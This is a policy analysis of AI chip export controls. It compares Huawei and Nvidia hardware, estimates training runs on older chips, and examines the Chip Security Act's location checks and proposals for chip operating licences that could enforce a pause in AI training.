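Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C accelerators, each with about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, into one system. According to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), the system can perform 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, can perform 180 quadrillion.

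Training on chips made on older process nodes takes more electricity. Shilov, in *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, puts the Huawei system's power at 559 kilowatts and the Nvidia rack's at 145, and the Huawei system uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. Patel and colleagues put the ratio at 2.5. Some of the extra energy goes to the 6,912 optical transceivers that link the Huawei chips, so the older node is not the only cause.

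At 40% utilisation, the 100-day run in the example would take about 480 CloudMatrix systems, with 185,000 chips. They would draw about 270 megawatts and use around 650 GWh. The same run on Nvidia hardware would take about 800 racks and 280 GWh. The extra electricity for the CloudMatrix systems would cost around $30 million. Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia, with up to 286 megawatts for AI equipment, would have just enough power to run them.

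The 16-bit comparison overstates Huawei's relative performance. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* notes that the Nvidia rack reaches 1,440 quadrillion operations a second with 4-bit numbers. Half of that speed depends on skipping zeros, which developers rarely do in training, and few would train a whole model in 4 bits. But 8-bit training is practical, and the Ascend 910C gains much less from it than Nvidia's chips do.

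Nvidia has since moved further ahead. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 13% of the peak 4-bit speed of Nvidia's GB300 and half its memory bandwidth, according to figures from the AI company MiniMax in Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips as domestic computing advances*. MiniMax nevertheless reports that its M4 model runs about as fast on each 950DT as smaller models do on each GB300. This is plausible because running a model depends heavily on memory bandwidth, where Huawei is less far behind, but it is little evidence of how the chips compare in training.

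### Models trained on Chinese chips

Several Chinese developers have trained models without Nvidia hardware. Most of these models activate only part of their parameters for each token, which reduces the computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token.

China Telecom trained its TeleChat3 models on Huawei's Ascend 910B with 15 trillion tokens, according to RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026). The largest has 105 billion parameters but activates only 4.7 billion, so its training took about 6 × 4.7 billion × 15 trillion, or 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is less than a thousandth of the run in the example. The company has not disclosed how efficiently the chips worked or how often they failed. Also in January 2026, Zhipu AI announced that it had trained an image model entirely on Ascend chips,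 according to the same article.

In mid-2026, most developers still used Chinese chips for less demanding work. According to the Shenzhen government, a Huawei-led team used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training is the shorter stage that teaches a finished model to follow instructions. Feng wrote that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at running models but struggling with training (2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*). At the time, no leading Chinese model was known to have gone through pre-training, the first and largest stage, on domestic chips (Shen, 2026, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*).

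China Telecom went further in November with Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. The company trained it on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs (Faisal, 2026, *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*). If training used 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as TeleChat3, it took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Even in 100 days at 40% utilisation, the cluster could do only 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, less than a twentieth of the example run.

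These projects show that 7 nm chips can train large models. They are weaker evidence about Chinese factories, because most Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs contain processors made by TSMC, as Patel and colleagues found.

Engineers have also had to adapt their models to the hardware. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports that Ascend chips have a lot of computing power relative to their memory and communication speeds. Huawei therefore chose a model shape that kept the chips busy, and reached 30% utilisation on about 6,000 of them. Similar software work raised utilisation by about a third in *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025). China Telecom redesigned its model architecture to suit the 910C, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). This work takes skilled engineers away from other research, but the resulting software can help later projects.

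### What can reduce the penalty

Cheap electricity helps less than the debate suggests, because electricity is a small part of the cost. The supply of power matters more than its price. An American company might wait years to connect another 150 megawatts to the grid, whereas China has since 2011 added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has, according to Patel and colleagues. Subsidies can cover the extra electricity bills. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that some Chinese local governments were cutting electricity costs by up to half for large data centres that used domestic chips. But *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that American data centres are much more cost-efficient despite China's cheaper power.

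Better algorithms matter more. Even at a threefold improvement each year, the lowest rate Barnett cites, they would offset the V100's entire energy disadvantage in about 13 months. Developers with newer chips can use the same algorithms, so they would keep their advantage, but it would still become feasible to train a dangerous model on older chips.

A developer can also train for longer, which proportionally reduces the number of chips needed. This only helps up to a point, because a developer that starts later can use better algorithms. If algorithms improve by a factor of *a* each year and the deadline is fixed, the best length for a run is 1 ÷ ln *a* years. This is 11 months when *a* is 3, but only three months when *a* is 60, the top of Barnett's range. An 11-month run would need about 140,000 A100s, slightly fewer than the number of H100s needed for a 100-day run.

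### What money cannot easily replace

Larger clusters break down more often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a cluster of 464,000 A100s would have one every six or seven minutes. Engineers can isolate faults and save progress more often, but all those chips also have to exchange data, and they sit idle while they wait for it. Utilisation on the older chips would therefore probably be lower than the figure used in the example.

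Poor yields waste factory capacity. *How Far Behind Is China in the AI Race?* reports that Huawei's yield has risen from 20% to 40%, with a target of 60%. The 185,000 Ascend 910Cs in the example contain 370,000 processor dies. If a wafer holds about 80 dies, SMIC would need about 11,600 wafers at a 40% yield. That is a small part of its yearly capacity, so the need for processor dies alone would not prevent the training run.

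Memory might be the limiting factor. With eight stacks each, those chips would need about 1.5 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, probably more than CXMT will make in 2026. A government can pay CXMT for its failed stacks, but it cannot buy more working stacks than CXMT makes. Chips are scarce outside China as well. CNAS (2026) expected manufacturing to limit the growth of AI computing for at least another year, so a wealthy buyer could not simply order three times as many older accelerators.

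The disadvantage also grows with time. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by about 49% a year. After three years at that rate, competitors would get 3.3 times as much computing power per dollar as a developer whose chips had stopped improving. Smaller transistors account for only part of this growth, so a developer confined to 7 nm could still achieve some of the gains by improving its chip designs.

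### What a state or a firm could still train

For a state like China, using older nodes would add tens of millions of dollars in electricity costs to a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. China already has enough chips for that run if the government can bring them together. A run ten times larger would be much harder. It would need about 1.85 million Ascend 910Cs for 100 days, more than all the accelerators Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Stretching the run to 11 months would reduce that to about 560,000 chips, but they would still need around 4.5 million memory stacks. The shortage of memory could prevent a run of that size even if the government were willing to pay for it.

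A firm is more exposed to higher costs because it has to compete for customers after training a model. The run in the example would cost about a quarter more with A100s than with H100s, which a leading developer could afford. With V100s it would cost 2.6 times as much, and each use of the model by a customer would also cost more. Without a subsidy or a protected home market, the firm would probably lose its business to rivals with better chips. A firm that only wanted to train one model during a pause would not face that competition, but it would still have to find the chips and a site with enough power.

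Older nodes offer much less protection against smaller training runs. At 40% utilisation, a single CloudMatrix 384 could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 96 days, using about 1.3 GWh of electricity that costs little more than $100,000.

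## What the Chip Security Act requires

The Chip Security Act is the bill before Congress that comes closest to mandating operating licences, although it would require location checks instead. As of early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the same defence bill as the Match Act, but Congress had not yet passed that bill.

### How the text changed

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the House bill in May 2025 with seven co-sponsors from both parties. The original text, Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. That July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) extended the deadline to a year and allowed other methods, including on-site audits.

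The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version with both changes on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42–0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In June Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a further version for the House defence bill. The main differences are as follows:

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text | June 2026 amendment |
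|---|---|---|---|
| **Deadline for the first checks** | 180 days | One year | One year |
| **Accepted methods** | Location verification | Audits, company attestations, signals or another approved method | The same |
| **Reports of possible diversion** | Compulsory | Compulsory | Optional |
| **Deadline for studying stronger methods** | One year | Two years | Two years |
| **If officials find a stronger method appropriate** | They must require it within two more years | They may require it within two more years | The same |

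Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, while the Senate's version had only been through committee. Negotiators then combined the two. Eastland reported in early December that they had not yet released the final text. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the Act had undergone "minimal changes", so the June amendment is the best guide to what Congress is likely to pass.

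The Act could still be dropped from the package. The White House often lobbies for changes at this stage, and a year earlier it backed an Nvidia-led campaign that got another chip bill, the Gain AI Act, removed. Nvidia is in a much weaker position this time because its chief executive has just had to answer senators' questions about smuggling.

### Which chips, and which checks

The June text covers chips and computers on the US control list for advanced computing if their makers designed or marketed them for data centres. It leaves out ordinary central processors and chips that mainly direct network traffic. The requirement applies when somebody exports a chip, reexports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An accelerator already in a Malaysian data centre would not need a check until somebody reexported or transferred it.

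Officials could accept any of four kinds of evidence that a chip had not gone to a restricted country:

1. Auditors periodically visit the approved site and count the chips.
2. An American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that officials consider reliable periodically attests that it can account for every chip. An American company would have to show that it keeps continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
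3. The chip answers a signal from a trusted server, which uses the delay to judge how far away the chip is.
4. The company uses some other method, or a combination, that officials believe gives "significant confidence".

The Commerce Department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might accept attestations from Microsoft for a data centre in Germany but require signals from a small cloud company in Malaysia. That would save effort where smuggling is unlikely, but smugglers would then have a reason to buy through the companies with the lightest checks.

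The duty to report diversion has changed more than the list of methods has. The 2025 bill required anyone with an export licence or other authorisation for the chips to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering.

The March 2026 text required a report whenever, after a reasonable time for repairs, a check still could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of restricted countries. This is much stricter, because a company would have to report a chip that had only stopped responding. But the June amendment says only that the final rule "may include" a duty to report, and officials would decide whom it covered. A Reuters summary in The Standard in early December said that chipmakers would have to notify the government of suspected diversion. Either the negotiators had made reporting compulsory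 again or the summary left out the word "may".

### Studies and deadlines

If the president signed the June version at the end of December 2026, the Commerce Department would have to work to this timetable:

- **Late July 2027:** It reports to Congress on the methods it plans to require and on what they would cost. It also says whether chips with these methods deserve looser export controls.
- **Late September 2027:** It proposes regulations and asks for public comments.
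- **End of December 2027:** It issues the final rule and begins to require the checks.
- **End of December 2028:** It reports on possible improvements, and repeats the exercise every year for three years.
- **End of December 2030:** If it finished the first of those later studies on the last permitted day, it would have until now to require improvements.

The later studies would examine how well each method resists tampering, whether it slows the chip and whether it introduces new security flaws. Officials would also have to estimate the cost of defeating the method on a large scale, which is the figure that matters most for smuggling. A check that costs $100,000 to defeat on each chip would protect a $31,000 accelerator well, but it would protect very little if the same $100,000 bought software that worked on every chip.

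The 2025 bill also required officials to study ways to check what work a chip was doing and to change how illegally acquired chips function. The June amendment omits both, though it lets officials study any other method of preventing unauthorised use.

### What the Act leaves out

The Act would help officials locate a chip, but it would not stop the chip from working. Infobae describes this as a limit of the system, which Representative Foster's planned bill on operating licences would address. Under the Chip Security Act alone, officials who learned that 1,000 accelerators had reached Shenzhen could investigate the seller and refuse its next application for an export licence, but the accelerators would keep working.

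The June text also does not apply to chips in the United States. An American company would have to account for its accelerators in Finland but not for those in Texas, even if it used both for the same training run.

Foundries would have no duty to add or run the checks unless they also designed the chips, so the Act does not use the foundry chokepoint. It would, however, let officials demand information about exported chips from anyone involved in making them. The Act does not direct officials to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, so the first checks would probably rely on software, firmware and people.

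Under the June text, nothing in the Act may be read as directing the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. This limit does not ban such mechanisms, and another clause preserves whatever powers the department has under other laws. Supporters sometimes overstate it, as when the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

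The department could also waive any of the Act's requirements. It would first have to find that the checks unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips that the rules don't cover. It would also have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

### How a signal can show where a chip is

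The signal method relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. It needs a server in a known place and a chip that holds a private key. A check works like this:

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends the result back.
3. The server stops the timer and uses the matching public key to confirm that the right chip replied.
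4. The server calculates the greatest distance that the signal could have covered in that time.

The signal has to go there and back, so:

greatest distance = speed of the signal × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum. If a server receives the chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip can be at most 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2, or 1,500 km, away. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, so the limit is about 1,000 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay.

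The 1,500 km limit is the safer one to enforce. A microwave link carries signals at almost the speed of light in a vacuum, so an owner who built one could evade a limit that assumed the slower speed of fibre.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. The southern tip of Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, is almost 2,000 km away. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 km, so it can't be in Hainan or anywhere on the Chinese mainland. A reply after 20 milliseconds proves only that the chip is within 3,000 km, so it might be in Guangzhou, or in Singapore on a congested network. The server can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, since congestion can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

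An owner cannot cheat by slowing the reply down, for the same reason. Using an ordinary computer near the server to pass the random number to a smuggled chip in China would not help either, because the message would still have to travel to China and back. To cheat, the owner would have to extract the chip's private key and copy it to a device near the server. How hard that is depends on how well the chip protects its key.

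The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a server there could rule out that a chip is in China only if the reply arrived within about 0.9 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign. CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That distance corresponds to a round trip of about 0.2 milliseconds at the speed of light, so the server would have to be very close to the data centre. Knowing the country is enough for most purposes, and the former engineer Tim Fist told Reuters that the method could provide that, according to TechSpot.

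A smuggler's simplest response is to keep the chip off the network. The server would then get no reply, and officials would know that the chip was missing but not where it had gone. Officials can readily use signals to clear honest owners, but can catch smugglers with them only if somebody has to explain each chip that stops replying. The optional reporting duty is therefore a serious weakness.

### Evidence on feasibility and cost

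In September 2026 CSET concluded that signals were the cheapest of the main methods, according to Infobae, which cites MIT Technology Review. The magazine also considers them the hardest to evade. The cost finding is plausible because a company can write the software once and use it on every compatible chip, while inspectors must visit each site repeatedly. It also fits CSIS's estimate that a worldwide network of servers would cost at most $12.5 million a year.

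Official estimates give little information about what companies would pay. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March text would cost the government $12 million between 2026 and 2031, mostly for ten extra BIS employees at an average of $240,000 a year each. It puts private-sector costs below a legal threshold of $214 million a year, but counts only the cost of giving officials required information. It leaves out the cost of the location checks themselves. Nobody is entitled to an export licence, so the office does not count new conditions on one as a cost that Congress imposes.

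According to Newsroom America, Foster remembers Nvidia's representatives privately reacting to the checks with "yeah, of course we can do this". His account is unconfirmed, and he is a sponsor of the bill. But he has designed chips himself, and in 2025 independent experts told Reuters that they agreed with him that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's products.

Nvidia's own software is better evidence than either. In December 2025 the company described a tool, later called Fleet Intelligence, that data centres could use to monitor their GPUs. It can identify which country a chip is in, using network delays rather than GPS, according to The Decoder. At first customers could choose whether to install it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. Nvidia made it generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge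 Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool. They would have to be able to show BIS auditors which chips they had and where they were. CBS News reports that Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

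TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the tool as a program on each server that reads data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The program is open source, so customers can examine it, and it cannot control the chips. It supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of GPU, but only the two newer generations can attest cryptographically that they are genuine. This leaves a gap for Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, because a dishonest owner could more easily fake their data.

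Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs when Nvidia made the announcement. This shows that the software works in ordinary data centres, which weakens the industry's claim that tracking might be infeasible. But 100,000 is less than 2% of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. The customers also installed the tool voluntarily and had little reason to attack it, so its success provides almost no evidence of how it would fare against a smuggler.

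Nvidia has also not said when the new requirement starts or how auditors will confirm a location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not said what happens to a customer that refuses, either. The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so it would not catch servers that a reseller diverted before they reached any data centre, which is what US prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case. The Act would help by making the checks a legal condition of export for every seller. Violations would carry the same penalties as other breaches of US export law.

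### Predictable inspections and long deadlines

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the bill as too weak. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the objections rest on the wording of the March text, and most apply equally to the June amendment.

The word "periodic" leaves room for audits on a predictable schedule. If a data centre knows that auditors come every January, it can bring back chips that it has lent to a forbidden user, pass the count and send them away again in February. Rehman points out that nuclear inspectors use random visits for this reason. The text does not require a fixed schedule, so the Commerce Department could write surprise visits into its rule. It could also combine audits with signals, which would show whether the chips stayed in place between visits.

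Staffing may be a bigger obstacle. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as so short of resources that it has found smuggling almost impossible to stop. The ten new employees in the official estimate would be busy with regulations, licence applications and reports, so companies or outside auditors would have to do most of the counting. Auditors chosen and paid by the data centre would be less likely to turn up unannounced.

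Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long, and suspects that the semiconductor industry lobbied to extend them. A year's wait for the first checks is hard to justify on technical grounds now that Nvidia has working software. But officials would still have to compare methods, consult the public and find ways to apply the rule in countries whose privacy laws restrict what data companies can send abroad. As Rehman acknowledges, the department could also act before the deadlines. The June amendment, however, ties the first requirement to the recommendations in the department's initial report, so a slow report would probably delay the checks.

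The criticism is stronger for improved checks, which might not arrive until the end of 2030. Nvidia now releases a new generation of accelerators roughly every year, so several generations could go on sale abroad with only the first, software-based checks. The 2025 bill would have required the department to adopt any improvement it judged appropriate, but the current version would let it study and recommend an improvement without adopting it.

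Rehman's last objection is that the department is allowed, but not required, to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. A compulsory record would help investigators immediately, and Rehman argues that governments could later use it to verify a treaty. Companies might reply that anyone who stole the record would learn who their customers are and how large their data centres are. The record would also leave out every accelerator in the United States, which would be a large gap for a treaty.

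## From location checks to operating licences that can pause computing

A location check can show officials where a chip is, but it doesn't stop the chip from working. A pause would also need chips that can be made to stop, a law that covers chips used domestically and an authority that no single country controls. The table divides the path from location checks to a pause into six stages and lists what each would add to the one above it.

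| Stage | New hardware | New law | New institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary location reporting** | None, since software on the server is enough | None | The chip company's monitoring service |
| **Compulsory reporting** | None | A condition of export | Officials and auditors who follow up missing chips |
| **Attestation** | A private key in each chip and a check on its firmware at start-up | A rule on what evidence officials accept | A register of genuine chips and approved firmware |
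| **Refusal to run without a licence** | A counter that the owner cannot reset and a shut-off that the owner cannot bypass | A duty to build and use them | A body that issues licences and hears appeals |
| **Coverage of domestic chips** | None | An act of Congress | A regulator for American data centres |
| **Shared signing authority** | Chips that accept only jointly approved licences | A treaty | An international authority with several key holders |

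The stages run from least to most control, but they don't have to come in that order. Voluntary reporting is already common. Google was tracking its own AI chips for security by May 2025, according to two sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Nvidia began with an optional service, Fleet Intelligence, but now intends to make foreign neoclouds use it. The Chip Security Act would make some kind of check a legal duty for exporters.

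Attestation technology is more developed than the law. When a recent Nvidia GPU starts up, it computes a digital fingerprint of its firmware and signs the result with its private key. Nvidia runs a remote service that compares the fingerprint with those of approved versions. The service can establish that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but it cannot stop the chip.

### What a licensing system could reuse

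In a location check, the chip signs and a server verifies, so Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the chip's private key the main security problem. With an operating licence, the authority signs the licence and the chip verifies it, so the owner must not be able to replace the authority's public key or bypass the chip's signature check.

The chip's private key would still be useful, because the authority could use it to confirm that the chip being licensed was genuine and had no licences saved up.

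Secure boot carries over to licensing more directly. A chip with this feature checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware before running it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that such a chip already has an extreme form of shut-off, because it will not start with unauthorised firmware. If the approved firmware included a licence check, secure boot would stop the owner from loading a version without one. Intel already sells something similar, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock processor features.

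The administration behind location checks would be more useful to a licensing scheme than the location servers. Those servers have to be close to the chips and time each reply very precisely, whereas a licensing server could be anywhere and take hours to reply. The administration would include a record of who holds each chip, contacts at each data centre and staff who investigate missing hardware. Tim Fist told Reuters that location checks would let BIS separate chips that smugglers had very probably not taken from those that needed investigation. A licensing authority would have to make the same distinction before it renewed each chip's permission to run.

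### What it would have to build

A licensing system needs a counter that the chip's owner cannot tamper with. The H100 already counts its operations, memory accesses and power use, but Ansari notes that firmware can access these counters, which Nvidia designed for debugging. Petrie's 2024 design also requires the chip to keep its record of used licences when it loses power, but his 2025 design does not.

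The shut-off has to be extremely reliable as well as hard to defeat, because a fault would stop a paying customer's machine, whereas a faulty location check leaves a gap in a register. If the licensing circuits wrongly stopped each chip once every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 such failures a day. At the rate Meta recorded while training Llama 3, the same cluster would already have about 47 interruptions a day, so licensing would increase the total by more than half.

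Licences would also face more determined opponents than location checks. Someone evading an export rule usually wants to avoid being caught, because discovery brings prosecution or the loss of future supplies. A government that had decided to keep training AI models through a pause might spend heavily on bypassing the licence controls in its chips and not care who knew.

Ansari argues that tamper evidence is a more sensible standard than tamper-proofing. Nuclear inspectors, for example, use seals that show whether anyone has interfered with equipment. This approach would suit a declared data centre that inspectors visit regularly. It would not stop anyone from running tampered chips at a secret site, where no inspector would see the broken seals.

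### How ready the technology is

In April 2026 Ansari rated the main mechanisms as follows:

- **Location checks by signal delay** were "near-term", meaning that they needed engineering but no fundamental research. Nvidia's software already works in ordinary data centres, so this rating looks cautious.
- **Licences that rely on the security features of today's commercial chips** were also near-term.
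- **Licences and off-switches that could withstand a state** needed research and development. They were technically plausible but had no working prototypes.
- **Control of training runs by several signatories** was speculative, and again nobody had built a prototype.

Ansari based these ratings on published work and chose the lower rating where sources disagreed. Chip companies may have made progress they have not published, but a government could not plan a mandate around it.

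CNAS estimates that developing secure chips would take 18 months to four years, and allows another four years for them to become sufficiently widespread. If work began in January 2027, both stages would be complete between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

A licence check in firmware could be ready much sooner, but it would be weak against a state. Anyone who found a flaw in the firmware could exploit it on every chip of the same model. Intel's SGX, which creates a protected area inside a processor, illustrates the risk, because researchers have repeatedly found serious vulnerabilities in it. Manufacturers normally patch such flaws, but an owner trying to escape a pause would not install the patch. CNAS's proposal to license only chips with up-to-date firmware would not help once an owner could run the chips without a licence.

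States also have resources that smugglers usually lack. They may be able to steal the key a manufacturer uses to sign firmware, or order a domestic manufacturer to hand it over. Their laboratories can open chips to study or alter them, and O'Gara and colleagues report that some of the equipment for this work is becoming cheaper.

A firmware licence might therefore be enough to restrain American cloud companies, which would risk a great deal by cheating, and resellers without a laboratory. It would offer little protection against a government that wanted to leave a treaty.

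Aarne and Petrie describe a flexHEG as a sealed enclosure containing the accelerator and a second processor. If someone broke in, it could erase its keys or permanently disable the chip. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected one version to take less than two years. Seventeen months later, Ansari still classed flexHEGs as needing research, which may be due as much to a lack of funding as to an error in the estimate.

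The difficulties are practical. An accelerator uses hundreds of watts, so the enclosure has to let heat out while keeping intruders out. Technicians could not open it for ordinary repairs. All the accelerator's data would pass through the second processor, and Ansari found nothing published on how much this would slow the accelerator down.

Petrie's security blocks have a different weakness, because they are scattered across the surface of the chip with no sealed boundary around them. An enclosure is easier to strengthen, but its security depends entirely on one processor. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and the enclosed design for agreements between states. Governments could then license chips at home some years before they had hardware that a rival state would trust.

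Governments don't have to rely on the chip alone to check what large data centres are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), describes six largely independent methods. One uses features inside the chip, two use external devices, and the other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that states will be able to get round the chip features and external devices until research makes substantial progress, but think the methods involving people could start with relatively little preparation. A pause in the next few years would therefore depend mainly on inspectors, informants and spies, whatever Congress does about chips.

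### Representative Foster's licensing plan

On 5 May 2025 Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a member of Congress and former particle physicist, was preparing a bill that would require regulators to write two sets of rules. One would be for tracking chips, to make sure they stayed where their export licences allowed. The other would prevent chips from booting if they were not properly licensed under export controls. Reuters described the boot control as more technologically complex. Foster thought it was time to discuss both in detail with chip companies.

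Two of his colleagues spoke favourably of location tracking, but Reuters didn't quote either of them on stopping chips from booting. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called on-chip location verification a creative solution that Congress should explore. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, also supported location tracking.

The Chip Security Act followed ten days later without a rule on booting. Foster explained the compromise in a talk, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*. He still wanted a licensing mechanism that would make a smuggled chip stop working, but the bill provided only for a study of additional mechanisms. By the June 2026 amendment, Foster's boot control was no longer in the text, even as a subject for research.

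Foster returned to the idea in November 2026. Infobae, relaying his interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027. The bill would require licences to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Foster also said that the scandal over Nvidia's customer Megaspeed had increased support among his colleagues. But he was describing support for pressing companies to confirm where their chips are, which is a much weaker measure than switching the chips off.

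To be fully useful for a pause, the new bill would need to require licences that expire through use. If a chip checked its licence only when it connected to a network, its owner could keep it offline and continue computing. The bill would also have to apply to American data centres, which Foster's 2025 plan would not have covered because it concerned chips licensed for export. Foster has not yet introduced a text, so both points remain open.

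### Whether one would lead to the other

Location checks could create demand for licences. If they identified thousands of missing chips that nobody could turn off, Foster would have a much stronger case. The checks would also give officials experience of imposing a security requirement on every exporter, and the Act's yearly studies would give engineers better evidence about tampering.

But successful location checks could satisfy the people who now want action. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the Act, said its purpose is to tag exported chips so that officials can tell which country they go to, Eastland reports. According to an August 2025 version of the text, published by the House Rules Committee, security mechanisms would make export controls more flexible and allow larger shipments to foreign partners. If location checks achieved this, officials worried only about smuggling would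 have little reason to demand expensive new circuits, and supporters of a pause would have to argue for those circuits without their help.

The Act could also encourage companies to settle on a design that suits only export control. Such a system only has to establish whether a chip has reached a restricted country. It does not have to cover American data centres, and it can rely on servers and keys owned by an American company. Once chipmakers and data centres had built around that design, they would resist paying to change it.

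Suspicion is another obstacle. According to TechSpot, Nvidia designed its software without any ability to disable GPUs in order to calm fears about backdoors and kill switches. Customers who install it are relying on that assurance. If Washington later used the software to disable GPUs, they might feel deceived, and Beijing would claim that its accusations about the H20 had been right.

Congress could reduce this danger by requiring a separate licensing circuit only in future chips, after giving buyers plenty of notice. The licensing system would then reuse less of the hardware and software built for location checks, but the experience of administering those checks would still be useful.

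None of this work would produce the trusted counter, the strong shut-off or the shared keys, because location checks do not need them. O'Gara and colleagues argue that researchers should develop such tools before governments know whether they will want them, because hardware takes a long time to change. Paying for prototypes and having independent experts try to break them would not commit anyone to a mandate, and it would shorten the wait for licences more than improving location accuracy would.

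### From an American key to a shared one

Several organisations could sign the licences. Nvidia already signs firmware and attests its own GPUs, so it could start soonest, but it would be policing its own customers and could not license a Google TPU without Google's cooperation. BIS would be the natural choice for exported chips. In either case, an American organisation would control the shut-off. Ansari considers this concentration of power the main objection to remote disablement, more serious than any technical problem, and found only conceptual proposals for sharing the authority among several jurisdictions.

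Washington could start with its own key and promise to share control later, but the promise would be hard to keep. A chip with an American public key built into its circuits would only ever accept licences signed with the matching private key. If Washington gave copies of the private key to other governments, any one of them could license chips during a pause. If it said it had destroyed its own copy, nobody could confirm this. A public key stored in firmware would be easier to replace with an international one, but an owner who gained control of the firmware could replace it too.

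In threshold signing, several parties create a key together, each holding only a share, so the complete private key never exists in one place. An agreed number of them can produce a signature that the chip checks like any other. They can later issue new shares to a larger group without changing the chips, although enough former holders could still sign if they had secretly kept their old shares.

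If the United States wanted to share control with allies first and China later, it would have to set up joint signing before foundries made the first masks. Beijing would still worry that the original members had kept their shares of the old key, but chips made after China joined could use a new key that China had helped to create.

Several organisations could share the signing most easily if one licence worked for every chip, as in Buterin's scheme. Individual licences would need far more signatures. If ten million chips each had 10,000 security blocks, and every block needed its own licence each week, the authority would have to sign 100 billion licences a week, or about 165,000 a second. One organisation could manage that with a modest amount of specialised equipment. Several organisations signing jointly would find it harder, because they would have to exchange messages for each signature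 or prepare enormous numbers of signatures in advance.

Foreign governments would also have to trust the device that checked the licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest three ways to build that trust: an international review of an existing design, a new design the governments create together, or duplicate parts from rival blocs. They mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, which gives other states some reason to distrust an American design.

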